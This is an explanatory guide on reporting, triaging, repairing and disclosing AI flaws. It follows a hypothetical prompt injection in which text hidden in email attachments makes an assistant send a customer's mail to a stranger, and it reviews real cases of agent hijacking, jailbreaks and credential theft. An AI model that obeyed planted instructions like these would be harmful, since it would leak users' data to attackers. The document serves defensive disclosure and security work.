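| In an attachment sent to the assistant | Mail leaves the inbox in 28 of 40 attempts | The filter misses the text, and the assistant sends mail without approval |
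| In the body of an email to the assistant | No mail leaves in 40 attempts | The filter catches the text |
| In a document given to the model on her own computer | The model obeys in 25 of 40 attempts | Larch's training leaves the model open to this attack |

The results point to all three companies. Quayside's filter may ignore attachments, or the email company may never pass them to the filter. She can't tell which from outside, so her report should present this as a suspicion.

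The quickest fix is for the email company to require the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything. This would protect the company's customers, but not other users of Larch's model or Quayside's filter.

### Choosing recipients

Finding where to report a flaw can be difficult. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, and existing channels follow different rules. For their paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of the best-known reporting systems, which belonged to AI developers, coordinators and public databases of AI failures.

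| Feature | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 3 of 12 systems |
| Allows public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 of 12 |
| Gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 of 12 |
| Required fields | From 4 to about 20 |
| Total fields | From 7 to 53 |

Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems. Many AI researchers didn't know that reporting channels existed or what would happen to a report. Channels often didn't make clear which flaws they accepted, and they sorted flaws into incompatible categories. Forms varied widely in how much information they required, and still left out details that engineers needed. Recipients seldom passed reports on to other affected companies. Few systems helped people whose evidence might be illegal to possess.

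The bookkeeper should write to all three companies. When a vulnerability affects several AI services, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each. She should use the security channels and lead with the result, that a stranger can obtain a customer's mail, because vendors most readily accept reports of breaches of a security goal.

Someone who finds a flaw might prefer to report it anonymously if they depend on the product for their work. But the company can't easily ask an anonymous source follow-up questions, so it could misunderstand a valid report and dismiss it.

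### A model report

Anthropic wants each report to cover one vulnerability and mention any plans to publish. The bookkeeper can send the same report to all three companies, with a covering line that explains each company's part.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Instructions hidden in an email attachment make the assistant send a customer's mail to a stranger. |
| Recipients | The email company (product), Quayside (hosting and filter) and Larch (model) |
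| Attacker | Anyone who knows the customer's address. The attacker needs no login, and the customer only has to request a summary. |
| Product tested | Web version of the assistant, default settings, United Kingdom, 3 November 2026 |
| Results | Attachment: 28 of 40. Same text in the email body: 0 of 40. Model tested alone: 25 of 40. |
| Known harm | None. All tests used invented mail in the reporter's own accounts. |
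| Suspected cause | Attachments may bypass the filter. The assistant can send mail without approval. |
| Possible stopgap | Require approval for every outgoing message. |
| Steps to reproduce | In a separate encrypted file, with the exact inputs and outputs |
| Disclosure | Nothing published. The reporter would like all three companies to agree on one date. |

The entry on disclosure helps recipients decide how urgently to act. Longpre and colleagues found that only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to.

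### FLARE-AI and the case for a shared route

Reporting a flaw to three developers is manageable, but a weakness shared by many models could affect a dozen. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in a dozen forms could take a day or more. Some finders will report to only one company.

A year earlier, Longpre and 33 co-authors had argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers need outside evaluators, and that those evaluators need legal protection and somewhere to send their findings. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre complains that people who find flaws either email the developer and never hear about the flaw again or shame the company on social media.

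Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the proposals. Evaluators would follow a checklist for good-faith research and reporting. Developers would protect responsible researchers and offer bounties for flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send standardised reports to everyone affected.

The argument for outside evaluators is strong, because customers use AI products in settings that no developer foresaw, and outsiders have expertise and independence that employees may lack. Most of the evidence that better reporting will speed up repairs comes from conventional software, where research cited by Longpre and colleagues shows that disclosure greatly sped up patches. That evidence is encouraging for the bookkeeper's flaw, which an approval step would largely fix, but it is less relevant to a biased ranking that nobody yet knows how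 to repair.

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is a free, open-source attempt to build part of this system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. The designers' compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it hides questions that don't apply. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

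1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. The bookkeeper would answer no, yes and no, and then see questions about an attacker but not about victims. A yes to the third question ends the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

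At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report and lets the reporter choose among them. It produces a file that recipients' software can read and sort. Reporters can also download the file without giving their names or storing anything on FLARE-AI's servers. The designers made central storage unnecessary partly because a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

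The paper describes automatic delivery of reports to dozens of organisations, but at launch only a few had agreed to receive them directly. One working route sends reports to CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC specialists review each report with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team, formed in 2023. They contact the affected companies if a report warrants it, and can issue CVE identifiers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

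Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and its designers left both questions to future research. The designers had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which exposed ambiguous terms and missing options. Because these researchers had agreed to test the form, the sessions can't show whether other people would fill it in.

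### Agreeing on confidentiality

Unlike an embargo, a non-disclosure agreement may never end. This especially matters to the bookkeeper because an agreement with one company could prevent her from warning the other two.

Anthropic's terms vary by programme. Its disclosure policy requires researchers to wait for written notice before they reveal a vulnerability, but it supports their right to publish eventually and lets them report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join, pays for certain jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. They think it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

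Anthropic uses more open terms for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can publish after coordinating the date with the company. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its hacking abilities. The two programmes involve different dangers, but the need to keep a weapons-related prompt secret doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or withholding it from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

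Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but allow finders to publish a general account once the flaw is fixed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Until such terms are common, the bookkeeper should notify all three companies before she signs anything with one of them.

### When nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He used the address that the company gives for such reports and included redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automatic reply, though one case can't show how often this happens.

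Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. If the bookkeeper hears nothing from Quayside after a week or so, she can resend the report through another official channel and ask whether it reached the right team. She can also ask the email company for help, because Quayside is more likely to answer a paying customer than a stranger. She should avoid anything that sounds like a threat or a demand for money, because it could disqualify her from a safe harbor.

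If that fails, she can go to CERT/CC. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also accepts voluntary reports through an encrypted web form (*AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, 2025). Because three companies are involved, she has reason to bring in a coordinator at the start.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already handled AI flaws that affected several companies. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks from two reporters. One affected eight AI services and the other seven, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before publishing on 25 April 2025, CERT/CC gave Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days' notice, Meta 38 days and X 17. The report also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but its list of notified vendors has no entry for Microsoft.

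DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the notice. It classified the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also names its service among those affected. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but readers can't tell which ones. The coordinator succeeded in warning competitors about a shared weakness but had much less success in getting them to say publicly what they did about it.

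### Material that is illegal to possess

Saving everything, as finders are usually advised to do, can make them criminal suspects. In many places it is a crime to possess or send child sexual abuse material, including synthetic images, and meaning to help may be no defence. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that a person can be guilty without intending any harm. They note that image and video generators are particularly prone to producing such material.

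Someone who comes across such an output should stop testing. She shouldn't take a screenshot, repeat the request to confirm the result or attach the material to a report. She can write down the time, product and account she used, then contact the authority that handles such material in her country and follow its instructions. A lawyer can advise her on what to do about copies that the product saved automatically. Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content, but of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this material.

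A safe harbor doesn't help here, because a company cannot authorise a crime. Researchers therefore can't test for this flaw in the usual way, by provoking it and counting the results. FLARE-AI's third question comes at the start so that people learn this before they reach a field for evidence.

### Why developers rarely warn one another

Developers could spare finders much of this work by sharing the reports they receive with competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do this, even when other models probably have the same weakness.

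A developer has several reasons not to warn others about a flaw. A warning may help a rival improve its product, and it reveals that the sender's own model failed. Attacks transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones, so the developer with the most resistant model would give more useful warnings than it received. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's dangers could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. That risk may even discourage a company from acknowledging a report.

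On the other hand, a criminal who can't break one model can try another. Every developer also suffers if an attack on one of them leads customers or governments to distrust the whole industry.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members share such information confidentially. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who list Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the members, want developers to use the agreement heavily and to publish figures on how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share many warnings or hardly any. The agreement also can't be relied on to reach a small company like Quayside.

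Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them and notify all affected developers at once, so that no developer has to decide whether to help a rival. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them. But under their proposal the participating developers would pay for the rewards, so the clearinghouse would depend partly on the companies whose failures it published.

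## Assessing and repairing a reported flaw

Quayside, Larch and the email company have now received the bookkeeper's report. Each must acknowledge it, reproduce the attack, rate its severity, find the cause, contain the damage, repair the flaw, test the repair and notify the people affected. Software companies have taken these steps for decades. The same steps suit AI products, but a fault in a trained model is harder to confirm, rate and remove than a missing check in a booking program.

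### Acknowledging reports in a crowded inbox

A good acknowledgement gives the reporter a reference number and a date by which she will hear more. This step is the same for software and AI, and AI has made it harder for both. In November 2026, Google's *Expanding Transparency* reported that duplicate reports to its bug bounty had reached 15 times their 2023 level. The average report was three times as long, because people now use AI agents to find vulnerabilities and write about them. If duplicates have lengthened as much as other reports, Google's staff have about 45 times as much duplicate text to read. Google did not give the total number of reports or the share that were valid, so it is unclear whether the average report has become worse.

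The quickest checks should come first. Staff followed this order at a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 200 reports arrived over two days. They gave a report a full review only after it had passed quicker checks, and they sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

McGregor and colleagues also recommend screening reporters by their past success, as the bug bounty company Bugcrowd does. This saves time, but it would put the bookkeeper, who has never reported a flaw, at the back of the queue. She supplied her exact inputs, so the email company could instead have a program run them in a test mailbox and move her report up if the attack works.

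Google is trying to improve the reports it receives. It will automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is repaired. One purpose is to let people and AI agents learn from valid examples.

### Reproducing an attack that works only some of the time

An engineer can confirm the booking program's fault in one attempt, because one patient's login opens another patient's letter every time. The bookkeeper's attack worked in 28 of 40 attempts, so an engineer who tries it once has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To handle this uncertainty, OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacks only if the hijacks work at least half the time. The table shows what such a threshold leaves out, assuming that attempts are independent and that every customer who receives the email asks for a summary.

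| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Mailboxes opened by one email to each of 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Over 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 99% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 100 |

The rule saves engineers a lot of work. If an attack works half the time, five attempts will nearly always reveal it, and five failed attempts after a repair are good evidence that the attack works less often than before. If the attack works only 5 per cent of the time, each check takes 59 attempts. The threshold also discourages people from generating 1,000 attacks by machine and reporting the ten that happened to succeed.

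But OpenAI's rule doesn't account for how easily an attacker can try again. It would exclude an attack that works 5 per cent of the time, even though someone using that attack has about a 64 per cent chance of getting into a particular mailbox with 20 emails. The rule also misdirects effort, because the finder must make the attack ten times as reliable to qualify, although the weaker version already proves that the flaw exists.

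The email company could keep a high threshold for paying rewards and use a lower one for starting an investigation. For example, it might investigate any attack that leaks mail in at least three of 100 attempts by its engineers. An attack with a 5 per cent success rate would meet that threshold about 88 per cent of the time.

Engineers may also fail to reproduce a real flaw because they are testing a different model. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online service usually can't tell which version they have. Suppose the email company's engineers get 11 successes in 40 attempts where the bookkeeper got 28. A gap that large would hardly ever happen by chance, so they should check whether the model or the settings have changed before concluding that she exaggerated.

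### Giving a severity score to a learned weakness

Security teams commonly rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its basic version turns the answers to eight questions into a score from 0 to 10. Four questions are about how easy the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs a login. Three are about harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one is about whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component.

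Small judgements can change the score. If the engineers count only the leak, the bookkeeper's flaw scores 7.5, or "high", when they decide that the customer does nothing to trigger it. It scores 6.5, or "medium", when they count her request for a summary as taking part. The questions don't cover how often the attack succeeds, so an attack that works 70 per cent of the time can get the same score as one that works 5 per cent.

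A flaw is harder to assess and repair when it belongs to a whole technology. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) imagined what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They began with gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can choose what answer a classifier trained this way gives, but the note had no CVE identifier.

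Spring and colleagues tried to score this weakness with CVSS, which bases scores on the reasonable worst case. For a training method, that includes the worst outcome in any product built with it, such as a car crashing after misreading the road. The weakness scored 10.0, the maximum, even though they had assumed no harm to confidentiality. They thought this score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault.

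The CVE rules of the time seemed to support giving gradient descent an identifier. Under them, a shared design got a single identifier if nobody could use it securely, and there was no known secure way to train a model by gradient descent. Several CERT/CC analysts still preferred to list it as a general category of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could be responsible for repairing it, and many models trained this way never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also have to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but the only known remedy was to build other protections around the model.

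Spring and colleagues then considered identifiers for individual trained models. Their example was a printed T-shirt that made two widely used image models fail to notice the person wearing it. A notice about this flaw could give practical advice, such as using infrared cameras. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have open identifiers for an unknown length of time. They saw some value in this as a warning to buyers, but did not recommend for or against using such identifiers.

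The worry about identifiers that stay open permanently is persuasive. A repair deadline means little if nobody can meet it, and staff who see the same unfixable entries every month may start to overlook the ones they can fix.

### The Copilot vulnerability and current practice

Recent CVE identifiers for AI products identify specific failures that a vendor could repair. A well-known example is CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has access to a customer's emails and documents. An outsider could have made Copilot disclose private material without the user clicking on anything.

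Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Microsoft reserved an identifier for it on 9 April. In May it repaired the service on its own servers, according to the security company Field Effect, and on 11 June it published the vulnerability's record. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the vulnerability and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

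The flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NIST. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST did not. If customers had needed to install the repair themselves, the choice of score could have changed their deadline.

CISA gave three short answers instead of a number: there was no known exploitation, attackers could automate the attack, and the technical impact was total. Spring and colleagues had suggested that this kind of scheme would be easier to adapt to machine learning than CVSS. A customer learns more from these answers than from a score of 9.3, but they also omit how often the attack works.

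Automatic tools can misread a record like this one. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave the Copilot vulnerability a 7 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. That was higher than the scores of about 94 per cent of the vulnerabilities it covers, although Microsoft had repaired the service 18 months earlier. The record has a tag for services that run only on the vendor's servers, and a company's software could use it to filter out such entries.

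Three identifiers from 2026 concern Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running AI agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, operates the service.

| CVE identifier | What an attacker could do | AWS's CVSS score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18830 | Use an agent's tools without the model running at all | 8.6 (version 4.0) | AWS changed its own servers |
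| CVE-2026-12530 | Run commands in an agent's isolated workspace | 7.3 (version 3.1) or 8.4 (version 4.0) | Customers had to update their software |
| CVE-2026-16796 | The same, by getting round the first repair | 7.3 or 8.4 | Customers had to update again |

The first case shows that an identifier can name one product when the flaw may also affect others. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that AWS had repaired the hosted service by 31 July. A comparable path was still present on 5 August in open-source code that, according to the finders, AgentCore builds on. The risk to other products that use this code depends on how much control they give outsiders over the messages an agent receives. A company that checks only whether it uses the product named in the record would miss this risk.

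Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes the other two cases, which show that an ordinary software repair can also fail the first time. All three faults were in the code around the model. A fault like this has a definite location and a vendor who can correct it, so it fits the CVE system much better than a jailbreak does.

### Finding the cause and containing the damage

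In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code. Nobody can do this when a model follows a planted instruction, but the code around the model may still contain an ordinary mistake. Suppose the email company's engineers find in their logs that their program never sent attachments to Quayside's filter. They can correct this in an afternoon, but Larch's model will still follow planted instructions that the filter misses.

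A similar mistake occurred in the DEF CON trial. Participants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and answers for harm. While reviewing the reports, the staff found that they had connected the two models more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected something harmful, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter design would have guaranteed a refusal. Some apparent failures of the models were therefore partly due to how they were connected.

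The company shouldn't wait for a full diagnosis before it limits the damage. It might switch off a page affected by a software bug, or take away an AI agent's ability to act. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to revoke a compromised agent's credentials, suspend its sessions and block outgoing traffic at the same time. They also want much of this automated, because an agent can do harm faster than a person can read an alert.

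The email company can require approval for every outgoing message as soon as its engineers reproduce the leak. It should then search its records for messages that the assistant sent to addresses found only in attachments. If there are any, the flaw has already caused incidents, and the company should warn the affected customers.

### Three repairs from 2026

In December 2025, researchers at Zenity Labs told AWS that an attacker could steal an AgentCore agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt. According to SC Media, the attacker could then reach other agents in the same customer account and region, and read their source code and users' conversations. Two ordinary faults in AgentCore made this possible: an outdated way of supplying credentials and default permissions that were far too broad.

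AWS had corrected the first fault by February 2026, but the excessive permissions lasted until at least September. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported overly broad default permissions in AgentCore's starter tools, and AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation. The later correction was a better repair because the warning protected only customers who read it and then changed the defaults. Both corrections reduced what a hijacked agent could steal, and neither depended on making a model better at recognising attacks.

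The second case concerns Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's email. It already had a safeguard that recognised hidden instructions and warned the user. As TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports, researchers at Salt Labs disguised their instructions so that Manus ran an attacker's code on its server before warning the user. They reported this through Meta's bug bounty, and the attack no longer works.

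The repair stopped one technique, but other disguises may still succeed. Salt Labs concluded that safeguards of this kind are "necessary but not sufficient" and that companies also need to control what the agent can do. The earlier tests also showed the limits of safeguards, as adaptive attacks defeated most published defences. If another disguise gets through, an agent that can't run code or reach other services will do the user much less harm.

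In the third case, the finders saw nothing to patch. Many coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they are working and follow whatever it contains. This is a feature that lets programmers tell an agent how to handle a project. Researchers at Forever Security found a malicious instruction file in a customer's downloads folder that could make an agent install malware and hand over access to the user's accounts. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the attack worked in the researchers' tests on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

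Forever Security compared the agents to a browser that displays a fraudulent web page, which is also working as its makers intended. Its advice was mostly for users, who should keep agents out of the downloads folder, read instruction files before an agent does, and leave approval steps switched on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had predicted that users would have to make more of the security decisions, because vendors would be unable or unwilling to repair many machine-learning systems.

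Vendors can still make the agents safer, even though the researchers were right that the agents contained no programming error. An agent could ask before obeying an instruction file it hasn't seen before, or ignore such files in any folder that websites can write to. Programmers would face some extra questions, and some would approve every file without reading it. Still, a vendor can change a default for all its users at once, without having to reach each of them with advice.

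### Why retraining lowers a rate

When the booking company adds its missing check, it removes the fault from every copy of the program that has the new code. Larch can't do the same for its model, though it can collect thousands of documents with planted instructions and train the model to ignore those instructions. This only makes the model less likely to obey them in text that resembles the examples.

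Suppose Larch retrains the model and repeats the bookkeeper's test of the model alone, without the assistant or Quayside's filter. The model obeyed the planted text in 25 of 40 attempts before retraining and in two of 40 afterwards. This is a large improvement, but with such a small sample the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, an attacker who can keep trying has a good chance of success, and rewording the planted text might raise the rate again.

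Retraining can also break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. For example, a model trained not to follow instructions in attachments may refuse a customer's request to fill in a form according to the instructions printed on it. CSET observes that repairs to machine-learning systems often fix a weakness only partly and make the system perform worse or cost more. Software repairs cause regressions too, but programmers can often work out which functions a changed line affects, whereas Larch has to find the side effects of retraining by testing.

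A filter lowers the success rate without changing the model, but it also blocks some harmless attachments. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of planted instructions and blocks 1 in 200 harmless attachments. If customers receive 100,000 harmless attachments and 20 malicious ones in a day, the filter stops 19 attacks and blocks 500 harmless attachments. The company could make the filter less strict, but then more attacks would get through.

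Quayside can switch to the retrained version in a day, but Larch can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded and may not even know who has them. Spring and colleagues noted that nobody keeps a list of which products contain which models or their descendants, so many people who need the warning may never get it. When a weakness makes an open-weight model dangerous to others, and not just to the person running it, some users also won't want to install the repair.

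### Whether prompt injection will ever have a complete repair

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, once seemed as hard to fix as prompt injection does now. Programmers eventually found a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command and supplies the user's text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command.

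In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this history may mislead people. A database treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model has no such distinction built in, and training and filters only try to add one afterwards. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

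He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He warns against blocking lists of suspicious phrases, because attackers can always reword them, and against any product that is claimed to stop prompt injection altogether. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

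The argument is strong for current language models. It doesn't rule out a different kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart, and David C says only that a full repair may never come. His practical advice makes sense even if he is too pessimistic, because companies need protection before researchers settle the question.

That advice is to limit the harm with ordinary software. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the assistant reads a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do. David C also recommends recording the tools an agent tries to use, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack.

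AWS offers another version of this approach. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff share one agent. The agent passes each employee's identity to the databases it searches, and the databases return only what that employee may see. If a planted instruction causes the agent to request the finance department's invoices while it is working for a salesperson, the database will not return them.

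This works against one user reading another's data, which was also the danger with the clinic's assistant. It would not have stopped the attack on the bookkeeper's email assistant, because the assistant was reading mail she had a right to see, and the harm came from sending it to someone else. AWS's specialists advise companies not to let any one component combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

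An email assistant needs all three to do everything its customers want, but not at the same time. The email company could have one component that reads strangers' messages but can't send anything, and another that sends replies only with the customer's approval. The approval screen should show the recipient and any mail included in the reply, because people soon get used to pressing "yes". This design would make the assistant slower and less independent, which is a drawback for customers who bought it to save time.

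### Testing the repair and notifying people

After the booking company adds its check, an engineer can repeat the original steps, run the program's usual tests and release a new version. The email company needs different tests for the two parts of its repair. Engineers can check directly that the approval step leaves the program no way to send a message without the customer's consent, but they have to measure rates again for the filter and the retrained model.

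They should repeat the bookkeeper's exact attack about 300 times, which would probably reveal even a 1 per cent success rate. They would learn little from this about other wordings, so they should also test new ones that Larch did not use in training. Testing the assistant on harmless attachments would show whether it still does its job.

Companies need to keep testing for a flaw after they close the report on it. Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw repaired in one version of a model can return in a later one. They want companies to save the examples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly.

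For ordinary software, a company can tell customers which version contains the repair. The email company's notice should list which risks it has removed and which it has only made less likely. For example, the company could explain that the assistant can no longer send mail without approval, but that planted instructions may still distort its summaries. It should send a separate message to customers whose mail may have leaked. It should also give the bookkeeper the test results before closing her report, because she may notice a case that the engineers missed.

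### Coordinated flaw disclosure and its trial

The biased ranking doesn't fit easily into this process because CVSS has no option that describes it and a single example proves very little. Cattell and colleagues designed coordinated flaw disclosure to include reports of this kind. The company first checks whether the reporter's examples support her claim, and then whether the behaviour conflicts with the intent and scope in its model card. It may reject the report if the examples are unrepresentative. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel.

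Suppose a customer reports 30 messages that the assistant ranked low, and she says the senders' names were the reason. The company replies that she picked the worst cases. Only the company has the rankings of all the other messages, so if it settled the dispute, it would be judging a complaint against itself with evidence that nobody else can see. An expert panel could examine the full figures in confidence and decide. Cattell and colleagues expected few appeals and suggested that the expert panels proposed for AI audits could handle them.

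The DEF CON event in August 2024 put parts of the framework into practice. The Allen Institute and its partners published a model card for OLMo with deliberately unachievable claims and invited people to prove them wrong. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges asked whether each flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the model card.

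The hardest distinction was between a single bad answer and a systematic flaw. Many participants came from computer security, where one working exploit is enough, and their most common mistake was to submit one example of a known failure. The judges responded by offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a general problem. They received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying the $50 reward for them at the end of the first day.

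One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks. But he learned to collect stronger evidence and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and that he would not have produced better evidence if the judges had kept accepting single jailbreaks. His case suggests that a company can teach reporters to meet a statistical standard, although he had experts in the room to help him.

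The event tested some parts of the proposal much better than others. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. But the great majority of reports concerned the content filter, so the event revealed little about how to judge claims of bias. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the company's own panel made the decisions, so the event was also a weak test of independent appeals. Because Cattell and Ghosh helped write both papers, a trial organized by people who had no part in designing the framework would be useful.

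Some repairs were changes to the model card. A participant who worked as a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although the card appeared to support that use. The judges accepted the flaw and changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the change will substantially reduce the risk for responsible users, citing lawyers who had given courts cases invented by chatbots.

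A corrected card helps a company that is choosing a model for a legal product. It does much less for someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice and has never heard of model cards, because the model still gives the same answers. A company that could close every report by narrowing its promises would also have little reason to improve anything. The common-use clause limits this tactic, because a use that enough people adopt comes back into scope even if the card excludes it. McGregor and colleagues add that a company without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. If a company did this for legal advice, the person with the eviction notice would see a refusal instead of an answer.

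## Setting the date for publishing a flaw

The bookkeeper asked Quayside, Larch and the email company to agree on one date for publishing her finding. The email company can limit the harm within days, but Quayside may need weeks to improve its filter, and Larch may never repair its model completely. Publishing now would let criminals try the attack on every customer, but she may never publish if she waits for a complete repair.

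An embargo gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime, and customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves. The vendor also has less reason to hurry while few people know its customers are at risk.

### The dispute over full disclosure

Supporters of full disclosure publish everything as soon as they find a flaw. They argue that attackers may already know about it, that users can at least stop using the product, and that embarrassment makes vendors act. Supporters of non-disclosure keep the details secret indefinitely, because many attackers would never find the flaw on their own and many customers install patches late. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, but people who accept it still disagree about who should choose the date.

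Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, favours a deadline set by the finder. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some were never made. Under the team's 90-day deadline, vendors repaired 95.5 per cent of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time, counting short extensions. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

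These figures show that vendors can meet a deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline caused the improvement, because Project Zero had no comparison group and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Vendors may also have gained some of the speed by delaying fixes for flaws reported by other finders, since the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

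Changing the details of a deadline may also have little effect. In 2020 the team tried waiting the full 90 days to publish flaws, even when a patch came early. Its manager, Tim Willis, said afterwards that the time vendors took to develop patches had not changed significantly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days*.

### The chance that someone else finds it

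Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is r, and the risk is the same every day. The chance of this happening during an embargo of T days is then 1 − (1 − r)^(T/365). The table compares a yearly chance of 5.7 per cent, RAND's 2017 estimate, with a hypothetical 50 per cent.

| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance of rediscovery at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
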